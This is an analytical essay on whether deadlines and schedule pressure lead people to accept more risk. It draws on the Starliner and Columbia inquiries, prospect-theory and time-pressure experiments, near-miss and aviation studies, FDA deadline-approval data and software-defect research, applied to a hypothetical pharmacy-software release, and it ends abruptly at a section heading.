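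However, the investigators did not list schedule pressure among their three root causes. They blamed NASA's hands-off supervision at the start of the programme, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture at NASA of taking greater risks in order to have two companies able to carry astronauts. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. This is pressure to launch at all, which a later date would not remove. The pressure also did not always determine NASA's decisions, since the agency postponed the crewed flight several times and eventually refused to bring the astronauts home in Starliner.

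In June 2026, NASA's inspector general gave the schedule a larger role. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* concludes that NASA was overconfident in Boeing and therefore accepted its unrealistic schedules, which led to shortfalls in hardware, software and simulator testing. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, quotes the audit as citing "pressure to adhere to this aggressive schedule". The two inquiries are compatible, since a schedule can contribute to poor testing without being the root cause of a failure.

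As with Columbia's foam, the classification itself became a problem. NASA took 21 months to class the flight as a serious mishap, although the costs were a hundred times the threshold. At first the programme investigated itself. Isaacman cited internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026), while NASA OIG attributed the delay to ambiguous reporting rules. Both explanations may be right, because ambiguous rules make it easier for people under pressure to choose the convenient label.

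### The objection from hindsight

Investigators who start from a disaster and look for schedule pressure will nearly always find some. All 87 shuttle missions that NASA flew between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia also had schedules. Suppose an organization launches under pressure 80% of the time and pressure doesn't affect safety. If it has two accidents, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both missions were launched under pressure. The Columbia board accepted that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution.

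The Columbia case gives this objection some support. Much of the compressed schedule that the board describes fell after the launch, between February 2003 and February 2004, so that part can't have overstretched the people who prepared Columbia. The board may also have been inclined to look for organizational causes. According to Spaceflight Now's *Report Synopsis*, the board decided early on to put the accident into context and thought the accident was unlikely to have been a random event.

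On the other hand, the board's staff reviewed 30,000 documents as well as drawing on more than 200 interviews, according to a talk published by the US Department of Energy. Hindsight can't change the label managers gave the foam loss in October 2002 or the slides they showed in December, but it can affect which documents investigators consider important, and it can bias interviews held after an accident. The Starliner team's 66 interviews have the same weakness.

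A fairer test would include the flights that landed safely. For each flight, researchers could record how many days of slack the schedule had before launch. Engineers who didn't know the dates or outcomes could then judge whether managers had labeled each open anomaly suitably. If the labels became too mild as the slack ran out, that would be evidence that schedule pressure changes standards, whether or not any of the flights ended badly. The board's comparison of the October foam loss with earlier ones is a test of this kind, but it covers only one decision, which managers made when they also had three astronauts to bring home.

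## Whether targets make people accept more risk and more warning signs

The NASA managers who discussed falling foam on 31 October 2002 had a target date, too few months to meet it, and a shuttle due to launch ten days later. The pharmacy team is in a similar position. An accident report can't easily separate the effects of having a goal, being short of time and being near the finish, because they nearly always occur together. Experimenters usually change only one of them. They have given people goals when they chose between gambles, given them only a few seconds to choose, or introduced a problem early or late in a flight or project.

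### How a goal turns a good result into a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s, holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they already have. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argue in *Goals as Reference Points* that a goal can serve as the reference point instead. In one of their problems, which Collins reproduces in *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day they set different goals and stop after the same number, which puts Sally just past her goal and Trish just short of hers. Most of the people Heath and colleagues asked expected Trish to feel more strongly about the result.

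Kahneman and Tversky later estimated how much a gain or loss of size x matters to a typical person:

Value of a gain = x^0.88

Value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The power of 0.88 means that each extra unit matters slightly less than the one before, and the multiplier of 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

Suppose the pharmacy company's managers score a release out of 100. Leaving warfarin prescriptions out of the first version would score 80 for sure. Releasing the complete program would score 100 if the warfarin miss was a fluke and 60 if it was a real fault, and the managers think these are equally likely. Both options average 80. The table shows how attractive each option looks when the managers judge it against different goals, counting an even chance as exactly one half.

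| Goal | Leave warfarin out (80 for sure) | Release everything (100 or 60) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 47.1 | Leave warfarin out |
| 60 | 14.0 | 12.8 | Leave warfarin out |
| 80 | 0 | −8.7 | Leave warfarin out |
| 100 | −31.4 | −28.9 | Release everything |

With a goal of 100, the sure option falls 20 points short and scores −2.25 × 20^0.88 = −31.4. The complete release has an even chance of reaching the goal, which scores 0, or falling 40 points short, which scores −57.8, so its average score is −28.9. The gamble is worth taking because falling 40 points short feels less than twice as bad as falling 20 short. The managers still judge the odds of a real fault to be the same.

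A goal therefore encourages risk only when the safe option would miss it. The switch at a goal of 100 does not depend on the loss weight of 2.25, because nothing counts as a gain and the weight multiplies both scores. That matters because Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) found in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that people differ widely in how they weigh gains against losses, and that not everyone minds losses more. The weight does matter at a goal of 80, because someone who weighed gains and losses equally would have no preference.

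If a team counts weeks of lateness as losses, the same curve suggests that it will be more tempted to drop a test when it might just make its launch date than when it is already two months behind. The first week late lowers subjective value by 2.25 units, and the tenth lowers it by only about 1.5.

### Evidence that goals encourage gambling

Larrick, Heath and Wu tested the theory in 2009 with three experiments on whether specific, challenging goals increase risk taking (Duke University, *Scholarly Works*). They expected results below the goal to feel like losses. Ordóñez and colleagues report that people with such goals chose riskier gambles and strategies than people with vague or easier ones. They also made larger demands in negotiations, which left less value for the two sides to share. Large demands are risky because the other side may walk away, and Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec (2002)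 found that ambitious goals led more negotiations to end without a deal.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that a target can change how much risk people accept. The results fit a changed attitude to risk better than a failure to notice it, because people choosing between gambles can see the possible outcomes. But participants could lose only their own winnings or their own deal, while the test lead would be risking patients' health and might be more careful.

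Studies outside the laboratory give mixed support to the idea that goals act as reference points. *Where There's Hope, There's Life*, an article about hope in health care, cites a study of 2.5 million putts by professional golfers. Pope and Schweitzer (2011) found that players sank putts for par, the number of strokes expected for a hole, about two percentage points more often than similar putts to beat par, perhaps because they saw falling short of par as a loss and worked harder to avoid it. Ordóñez and colleagues cite research suggesting that New York taxi drivers go home once they have earned a daily target, even on rainy days when fares are plentiful. But Farber (2015) later examined five years of the city's taxi records and found that drivers generally worked longer when they were earning more, which makes the taxi example much weaker.

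Ordóñez and colleagues call the effect of goals on risk a distortion, which is too strong if missing the goal means losing everything. Suppose the company's only customer will cancel unless it gets the complete program on 1 May. A release without warfarin would then be worthless to the company, while the complete release would have an even chance of working. In *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, Jarecki and Rieskamp asked people to make a series of risky choices to reach a minimum total, and the participants' choices came close to the mathematically best ones. A version of prospect theory in which the reference point moved with the distance to the goal best described 63% of participants. Taking more risk to reach a target can therefore follow from the psychology of loss or from a sensible plan. The company's plan would still be bad for patients if it ignored the harm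 a real fault would do to them.

How people treat risk after reaching a goal is less clear. The table predicts caution, but a 2010 paper that Larrick co-wrote describes a "cushion effect", in which meeting a goal gives people a margin they feel able to risk. A team that finishes its tests a week early may use that week to look for faults, or it may feel secure enough to add an untested feature.

### Decisions made in a few seconds

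Time pressure does not reliably make people take more risks. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences* (Belli et al., 2024) combines 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. These percentages ignore the size of each effect, so they don't establish that time pressure makes people more cautious on average.

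One of the earliest experiments found that time pressure made people more cautious. In *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) gave 36 people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between two gambles with the same average payoff. Those with 8 seconds took less risk. They also tended to spend more time looking at how much they could lose and how likely that was, whereas people with 32 seconds preferred to look at their possible winnings. Hurry seems to have drawn their attention towards the danger, the opposite of the effect expected in a rushed team under the attention view. However, the possible loss was one of a few figures they could call up at will, whereas a tester has to know where to find a danger before she can give it priority.

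Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus fugit*, found that the effect of time pressure on risk-taking depends on whether people face gains or losses. In the paper's 2011 version, 176 students in Amsterdam chose between gambles, some with four seconds for each choice and others with up to a minute, though those with a minute typically took about six seconds. Time pressure made no difference when all the outcomes were gains. When all were losses, unhurried students leaned slightly towards gambling and hurried ones towards the safer choice. If a team that is behind its target feels it is facing losses, time pressure might partly cancel the target's effect on risk-taking.

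*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking study from 2026, found the opposite. Participants saw choices described in terms of gains or losses, and time pressure made them gamble more when the description emphasised losses. They also searched for less information overall. An experiment in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* (2015) matched Kocher and colleagues' result for losses that people read about, but found no effect when people learned the odds by trying the options. The evidence is too mixed to tell whether time pressure would strengthen or weaken the effect of a missed goal on risk-taking.

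Kocher and colleagues also offered students gambles that mixed gains and losses. Hurried students avoided gambles in which a single possible loss stood out among several gains. They chose gambles in which a single gain stood out among losses, although the alternative had a better average payoff. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry ask whether an option gives them a chance of at least breaking even. The complete program might attract a hurried manager for the same reason if it is the only option that meets the 1 May promise in full. In the same experiment, students who saw the average payoff of each gamble chose between mixed gambles more in line with those averages, with or without time pressure, so an estimate of expected harm at the top of the test summary might help.

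Hurry may also make people less consistent without changing how they feel about risk. Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, asked 43 current and former students in Basel to make 240 choices between gambles, with two seconds for half of them and thirty for the rest. The students chose the riskier gamble more often under pressure. To find out why, the researchers fitted a model in which

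Chance of choosing the riskier option = Φ((U_risky − U_safe) / θ)

Here U is how attractive an option is to that person, θ is how erratically she chooses, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If U is 0.25 lower for the riskier option and θ is 1, she picks that option 40% of the time. If haste doubles θ to 2, she picks it 45% of the time, even though her taste for risk hasn't changed. Olschewski and Rieskamp found that time pressure mainly made choices less consistent and slightly increased the number of people using simple rules of thumb. They found no systematic change in people's taste for risk.

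This kind of inconsistency could still do a lot of damage at a release gate. A head of product who approves 10% of dubious releases when she has time to think would approve 26% if haste doubled θ. She would also turn down 26% of the good releases instead of 10%, so a company that looked only at her overall approval rate might see no change. Dror, Busemeyer and Basola predicted a similar pattern in a card game like blackjack, and *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reports that they found it. Players under time pressure became more cautious when the risk was low and bolder when it was high, as they would if their choices had become more random.

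In the meta-analysis by Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, pressure favours risk taking more strongly when researchers compare it with no pressure than when they compare high pressure with low. The second comparison fits companies better, because they nearly always have some deadline. People who learn the odds by trial and error also take more risk under pressure than people who read the odds. The test lead has watched the program catch almost every dangerous prescription, while the head of product will only read the figures, so haste might affect the test lead's judgement more.

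An experiment in which people have two or four seconds to choose a gamble provides little evidence about the effects of fifteen weeks of schedule pressure. It is closer to the last meeting before a release, when people have an hour for twelve tests and someone has to leave on time.

### When luck hides a warning

A test lead has to work out what an unexpected result means, without the stated odds of a laboratory gamble. Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 experiments show how a good outcome can distort that judgement. Students, NASA staff and space contractors evaluated Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Because time was short, Chris had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

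Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be lined up with the sun so that it could keep sending data. In a third version, the alignment was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost. Chris made the same decisions in all three versions. People praised Chris's decisions and leadership about as much after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, but thought much less of Chris after the loss.

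A near miss can also lead people to take the risk themselves. In another experiment, described in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), participants operated a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40% chance of disabling the rover. Three-quarters of the participants who knew the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those without that information.

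This may be reasonable. If the risk was 40%, the rover had only a 22% chance of surviving three storms in a row (0.6³), so an operator with three safe drives behind her could suspect that 40% was too high. Dillon and Tinsley found a different explanation: the earlier escapes made the drive feel less dangerous to people who still accepted the official probability. In Weber and colleagues' formula, this lowers the risk people perceive without changing their aversion to it. They would sincerely call the drive acceptable even though they could give the correct odds.

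The pharmacist's lucky catch in March could reassure the pharmacy team in the same way, though its effect may depend on how people describe it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished near misses that seem to show resilience from ones that show vulnerability. People who read that a house had come through past hurricanes undamaged became less willing to insure it. This complacency shrank or disappeared when the story made clear how easily the harm could have happened. The team could reduce complacency in the same way by noting in its report that another pharmacist would probably have handed over the drugs.

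Having to explain a rating to senior managers also helped. In a follow-up, NASA managers and contractors who expected to justify their assessments judged a manager whose spacecraft was saved by luck as harshly as one whose spacecraft was lost. Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues (2016) later found that people recognized near misses more readily when the organization stressed safety or the importance of the project. These remedies take very little effort, although a senior manager who badly wants the launch may be the wrong person to explain a rating to.

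The researchers found that people forgive a rushed decision when it turns out well. This does not show that a launch target makes people more tolerant of warnings, because Chris was short of time in every version of the story and the researchers changed only the outcome. Over several releases, forgiving such decisions could set the precedents that turn an exception into a routine, as harmless foam losses did at NASA.

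### Pressing on when the end is close

Aviation researchers use the term "plan continuation" for carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough that a new one is needed. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared weather radar data with the paths of airliners arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth. About two-thirds of the planes that met thunderstorms flew through them instead of going round. Planes were more likely to fly through if they were more than 15 minutes late, close to the airport, behind another plane or flying after dark.

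These were professional crews with their own lives at stake, so the study is more relevant to a product release than experiments in which students choose between gambles. It also measured lateness and closeness to the runway separately. But storms cause delays, so late planes may have flown more often on days when storms covered the area and left fewer ways around them. Crews near the runway also have less room to turn. A pilot may follow the plane ahead because its safe passage is evidence about the storm, though only weak evidence, since storms change within minutes.

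Experiments can remove some of these difficulties. O'Hare and Smitheram (1995) asked pilots to decide whether to continue a flight into worsening weather. Pilots who thought about the options in terms of what they would gain were less likely to continue than those who thought about what they would lose. Prospect theory predicts this, and the study tested it on people making a familiar kind of safety judgement. Because the researchers changed how pilots saw the choice, the result doesn't depend on lateness or distance from the airport.

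Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) tested whether pilots are more likely to press on when they are close to their destination by having them meet bad weather either early or late in a simulated flight. Pilots who met it early flew on for longer before diverting and gave more optimistic estimates of the weather. Experienced pilots turned back sooner. The researchers concluded that pilots pressed on at least partly because they misjudged the conditions, and not only because they became more willing to take risks as they invested more in the flight. However, the simulation lacked some pressures of a real flight, such as passengers with connections to catch and the cost of a hotel after diverting.

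Research on projects gives stronger evidence that people are more willing to continue when they are close to finishing. Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better plane. About 85% wanted to spend the last million, compared with 17% of people who were asked to put a million into the same plane without having already spent anything on it. Psychologists took this as evidence of the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of money they can't recover. But the first group's project was also nearly finished, which may have influenced their choice.

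Conlon and Garland (1993) varied how close a project was to completion separately from how much had already been spent on it. People were much more willing to continue when the project was nearer completion, while the amount spent made little difference. Garland and Conlon later suggested that as the end approaches, finishing becomes a goal in itself and displaces the original reason for starting, such as making a profit. Moon (2001) found effects of both completion and past spending, so nearness to completion doesn't explain everything that earlier researchers attributed to sunk costs.

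It can make sense to finish a project that is nearly done, because little of the cost remains. If the last million would bring in two million, the company should spend it, however badly the first nine turned out. The pharmacy team could easily misapply this reasoning to safety. Finishing 90% of the program reduces the cost of completing it, but not the harm from a missed warfarin interaction. Eight good results out of twelve don't mean that the program is two-thirds of the way to being safe, because the odd result may matter more than the other eleven combined.

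Nearing the end of a task may also change how people act without their intending it. *Forcing your luck* (Becker and van der Pligt, 2015) describes three studies of games of chance, in the laboratory and on television. Players put more effort into their actions as the end of the game approached, although effort couldn't affect whether they won. The players said the change was unintentional and didn't think it helped. If a release date has a similar effect, the test lead could work harder in the last nine days without having decided that the date matters more than the warfarin miss.

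Ordóñez and colleagues cite the Everest disaster of May 1996 as an example of leaders becoming too attached to a goal. Rob Hall and Scott Fischer, two experienced guides, kept leading clients towards the summit too late in the day, and both died in a storm. Ordóñez and colleagues blame the two leaders' decisions for all eight deaths on the mountain, but three of the dead belonged to an Indian expedition on the other side. They rely on the organizational scholar Christopher Kayes (2006), who lists warning signs in such leaders, including a narrow goal, an idealized picture of the future, public expectations and attempts to save face. The pharmacy company's announcement in January created at least the public expectations. On Everest, though, the goal, the lack of time and the nearness of the summit all encouraged the leaders to continue, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered.

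Whether a later release would help the pharmacy company depends on which of these makes people accept more risk. Moving the release to 22 May would give the test lead three more weeks, which helps if the problem is a shortage of time. If the problem is the goal, the new date would become the new reference point, and leaving warfarin out would still look like falling short. If the problem is closeness to the finish, the team would again be nine days away on 13 May, with even more of the work done.

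## Whether products approved near a deadline are less safe

Most participants in the experiments on gambles and unfinished projects made decisions that could not have hurt anyone else. To find out whether deadlines make products more dangerous, researchers need years of records about the people who used hundreds of products, some approved close to a deadline and others not, and they can get these records for prescription drugs.

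### A deadline that Congress set and then moved

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limit when it reviewed a new drug. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, describes how Congress then introduced deadlines. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for standard ones. Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months in 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

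The FDA's deadlines are what economists call a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes the conditions much as an experimenter would. Congress imposed the deadlines on hundreds of drugs without knowing what the reviews would find. A company that sets its own launch date can move it when tests go badly, so the products it ships on time may be the ones that were easiest to get right. But Congress did not choose which drugs the FDA would approve in the last weeks before a deadline, and those drugs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

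The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the new law, the approval rate for priority drugs in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth month and twelve times the rate in the eighth. Before the law, the rate had been lower in the sixth month than in either of those months. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month of review when that was the deadline, and in the tenth month once Congress had moved the deadline there. Because the peak moved with the deadline, it probably doesn't reflect how long a review naturally takes.

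Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) then followed 313 drugs after approval. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Of the drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14% had such a problem, compared with 3% of the rest. The researchers found no link between safety problems and the length of the review.

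The finding on length helps to answer the objection that dangerous or complicated drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. If that were the whole explanation, the drugs with the longest reviews should have turned out worst. But reviewers might also approve the clear cases early and hold the doubtful ones until they have to decide, letting a drug run past the deadline only if its maker is producing new evidence. The drugs approved just before the deadline would then be the riskiest, even if nobody hurried.

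### A dispute over a handful of drugs

The FDA pointed out mistakes in the 2008 data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The rate for near-deadline drugs was therefore about three times as high, down from nearly five times in the original figures.

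Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs with problems among those approved near the deadline and 11 among the rest. If the near-deadline drugs had done no worse than the others, about four of them would have had problems. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the result depends on a small number of drugs. If four of the 13 had been counted by mistake, the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level.

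Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs. They accounted for the disease each drug treated, the year its maker applied, its priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and how many drugs the company had already brought through the FDA. The table gives their results, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for rare events a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities.

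| Event after approval | Near-deadline drugs compared with the rest | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Maker discontinues a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The range for withdrawals is so wide that the figure of 6.9 is a poor guide to the true size of the effect. The direction of the effect is more consistent, as Carpenter and colleagues never found a statistically significant result in the opposite direction when they compared near-deadline drugs only with similar drugs or changed other details of the analysis.

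Haste may do harm through a drug's label, which tells doctors about doses, dangers and patients who shouldn't take it. Reviewers usually settle the label at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff expressed concern about having too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors reported a rush to finish labels. Drugs approved near a deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers, though only one of two analyses found a statistically significant difference. Some of the later black-box warnings may therefore have belonged on the label from the start. The pharmacy company would make a similar mistake if it released its program without telling pharmacists to double-check warfarin prescriptions.

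The FDA's side also disputed the 2012 results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could produce the same pattern) and that the data still contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding such variables, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship between the deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written a letter responding to the 2008 study.

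Their result weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. Withdrawals and new black-box warnings are rare, and adding variables can make an estimate from so few events less precise, so a real effect might lose its statistical significance. But if reviewers had been leaving the doubtful cases until last, the link should also fade once researchers account for differences between drugs.

A later study in the medical journal *JAMA* supports Carpenter. According to BMJ's summary, researchers followed a group of new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and recorded 123 safety events, including 61 boxed warnings and three withdrawals. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent (95% range 1.2 to 3.1) among the 52 drugs that the FDA approved within 60 days of their deadlines. They were less than half as frequent among drugs it reviewed in under 200 days. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem,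 although a quick review may mean that the drug was an easy case. The study covered some of the same drugs as the earlier work, so it isn't a fully independent check.

If rushing does harm, deadlines might raise the total number of dangerous drugs. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But a real increase could be hard to detect. If 28% of drugs were approved near a deadline, and the corrected rates of serious problems were 15% for those drugs and 5% for the rest, the overall rate would be 7.8%. If rushing caused the whole gap, the rate without deadlines would be 5%, and a few hundred drugs in each period would often be too few to detect the change. The fees also paid for extra staff, who may have made other reviews safer.

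A more basic objection is that reviewers can't find some dangers however long they look. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, conclude that reviewers could not have discerned these later problems from the data they had, so the problems may have been unavoidable. For example, if a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of containing no cases, and then another month reading the results wouldn't help. However, they based this conclusion on features of an application that are easy to measure, and it is hard to measure how carefully people discussed a label.

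Drugs approved just before a formal deadline have probably had more safety problems than others, perhaps two or three times as many. It is less certain that haste caused these problems, because nobody has ruled out the possibility that the doubtful drugs were decided last. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm even if haste did cause the problems.

### The rush before the holidays

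Dates with no legal force have a similar effect on timing. Cohen and colleagues collected 3,312 US drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the European and Asian ones, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

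Formal targets can't easily explain this pattern. They limit how long a review takes, differ from country to country and don't require a certain number of approvals by December. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a quota would more likely produce a rush then. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times in the same year. The American estimate was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level, but the European estimate had stronger statistical support. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in Europe. A rise of nine percentage points in December's share of the year's approvals was associated with about 10% more reports for each December drug, as one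 would expect if a bigger backlog led to hastier reviews.

Reports of adverse effects are a less reliable measure than withdrawals. Many cases go unreported, and drugs that more people take tend to get more reports. Cohen and colleagues found that US drugs approved in December still had more reports after adjusting for how often doctors prescribed each drug.

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether agencies left their hardest cases until December. Drugs approved in that month were no more likely than others to have a new chemical structure or to be the first to act on a particular target in the body. Companies might instead have timed risky applications to fall due in December, hoping for a lenient review. To do this at the FDA, they would have had to submit standard drugs in February and priority drugs in June. The researchers found no surge in applications in those months, and drugs due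 in December had no more adverse reports than others.

That last result also raises a problem for their explanation. Drugs due in December are presumably more likely to be approved in December, so if hasty December reviews did harm, these drugs should look at least slightly worse. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether they do.

The holiday results are weaker still. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 2.4 times as many adverse reports as others, which seems to support a holiday rush. Those approved in the week before Lunar New Year also had about 67% more reports of deaths, even though American reviewers had no obvious reason to hurry then and their approvals did not surge. Both differences were statistically significant, but few drugs win approval in any single week, so one or two with many reports could produce either result. The December and month-end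 estimates depend on far more drugs.

Cohen and colleagues use the December estimate to calculate how many deaths might result. The US and European agencies approve about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time attracts about 1,200 adverse reports on average. If each December drug attracts 20% more, the extra reports total about 18,500. Deaths make up 7.6% of US reports, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions give as many as 9,000. This calculation assumes that hasty review caused all the extra reports and that the drugs caused every death in them.

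The researchers say they don't know whether the rush leaves the public worse off. They couldn't measure how much patients gained from the drugs. If regulators are usually too cautious, being more lenient in December might also bring them closer to the right standard, though relaxing it only before Christmas would still make little sense.

Reviewers could also clear their backlog by rejecting drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers lean towards approval because the public and Congress notice the number of new drugs at once, while harm can take years to appear. But the researchers had no dates for rejections, so they couldn't check whether rejections also surge in December. If rejections rose as much as approvals, reviewers might be making more decisions overall, perhaps with more wrong approvals and more wrong rejections.

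### Software written in a hurry

Drug reviewers judge a finished product, but a software team is often still building its product when the deadline approaches. Haste can therefore introduce faults as well as let existing ones through. Kuutila and colleagues found nine papers in which time pressure was associated with lower quality and three in which it was associated with higher quality, although two of those three results were far from statistically significant. Most of the papers that measured efficiency found that teams worked faster or with less effort under time pressure.

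Some of the evidence comes from real projects. According to Kuutila and colleagues, Cataldo (2010) measured pressure by how many tasks developers had to do at once. Expected defects were 47% higher at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2011) studied 1,195 features of one large program and found that features with more development time were less likely to fail when the team combined them with the rest of the program. This is consistent with haste causing faults, but a feature may also get too little time because it was harder than expected, and it might have failed anyway.

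Other field studies found little or no effect. Agrawal and Chari (2007) examined projects at companies with the highest rating for well-organized software development. Defects rose slightly with schedule pressure, but chance could easily explain the increase. Hale and colleagues (2011) found no significant increase in defects on hurried projects at another company with established procedures. Good procedures may protect quality when time is short, or these studies may have been too small to detect an effect.

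Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, reported that moderate schedule pressure shortened software projects and reduced the work they took, while heavy pressure did the opposite. They found no significant effect on quality. But they left out basic details such as the number of projects, and later work did not fully confirm the pattern.

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, analysed 66 projects and found the U-shaped pattern only for budget pressure. Projects were faster under more schedule pressure throughout the range they studied. Kuutila and colleagues classify the same data as showing worse quality under schedule pressure and better quality under budget pressure, but these are simple correlations that don't adjust for project size or complexity. The pharmacy company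 therefore can't assume that there is a level of schedule pressure below which quality won't suffer.

Counts of faults found before release can also be misleading, because a team that tests less finds fewer faults. Suppose a hurried program contains 100 faults and its testers find 60, while an unhurried program contains 80 and its testers find 72. The hurried program appears to have fewer faults, but its customers receive 40 undiscovered faults, compared with eight in the unhurried program. Counts of faults that customers find after release avoid some of this problem, but they depend on how many people use the program.

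In an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, testers with less time found fewer defects in total but more per hour. The researchers calculated that a group of hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, though some reports would be duplicates. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that time pressure lowers quality mainly because people spend less time on the work. If so, the pharmacy team could recover some of the quality it loses on a tight schedule by bringing in more pharmacists for short sessions.

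The damage may also depend on the kind of work. A case study at one telecoms company attributed 40% of defects to time pressure, including 70% of faults in how the program carried out a calculation but only 17% of missing or wrong functions. Checking drug combinations is closer to calculation. However, people who trace the cause of a defect afterwards may find it easy to blame a deadline, much as accident investigators do.

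### What the people deciding knew

Records of withdrawals, adverse effects and defects can show that products approved near a deadline turn out worse, but not what people noticed at the time or how they judged it. Suppose an FDA reviewer approves a drug two days before her deadline, and it later damages patients' livers. She may have overlooked a few abnormal blood tests. She may have noticed them and judged that patients needed the drug anyway, or her office may have come to regard such results as normal. The drug's safety record would be the same in all three cases.

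Such records also do not show that anyone hid a problem. Some experiments suggest that pressure can make people more open about problems. Kuutila and colleagues describe one experiment in which people short of time were more willing to report bad news, and another in which they were less willing to continue a troubled software project.

Researchers could go back to the original files for each drug that later needed a new warning and check whether the application contained signs of the danger and whether reviewers had discussed them in writing. A written discussion would show that the reviewers knew of the danger. If the signs were there but nobody mentioned them, the reviewers may have missed them or decided not to write them down. If there were no signs, more time with the application would not have helped. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with the rest would show which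 of these cases was more common near the deadline.

A single company usually has too few releases to learn much from its safety record alone. If a company rushed five of its ten releases, and the corrected FDA rates of 15% for rushed products and 5% for the others applied, it should expect about one serious problem in total. It would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none, even though rushing tripled the risk.

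## Whether a rushed safety judgement can be sincere

Suppose the pharmacy program goes on sale on 1 May, and in June a patient bleeds to death after the program misses a warfarin prescription. The test lead had signed a statement that the program was safe enough. Investigators could not tell from her signature or the patient's death whether she believed it. They would need to read what she wrote before anyone was harmed. They could also check whether she did anything she would have avoided if she had doubted the program.

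### Four states of mind behind "safe enough"

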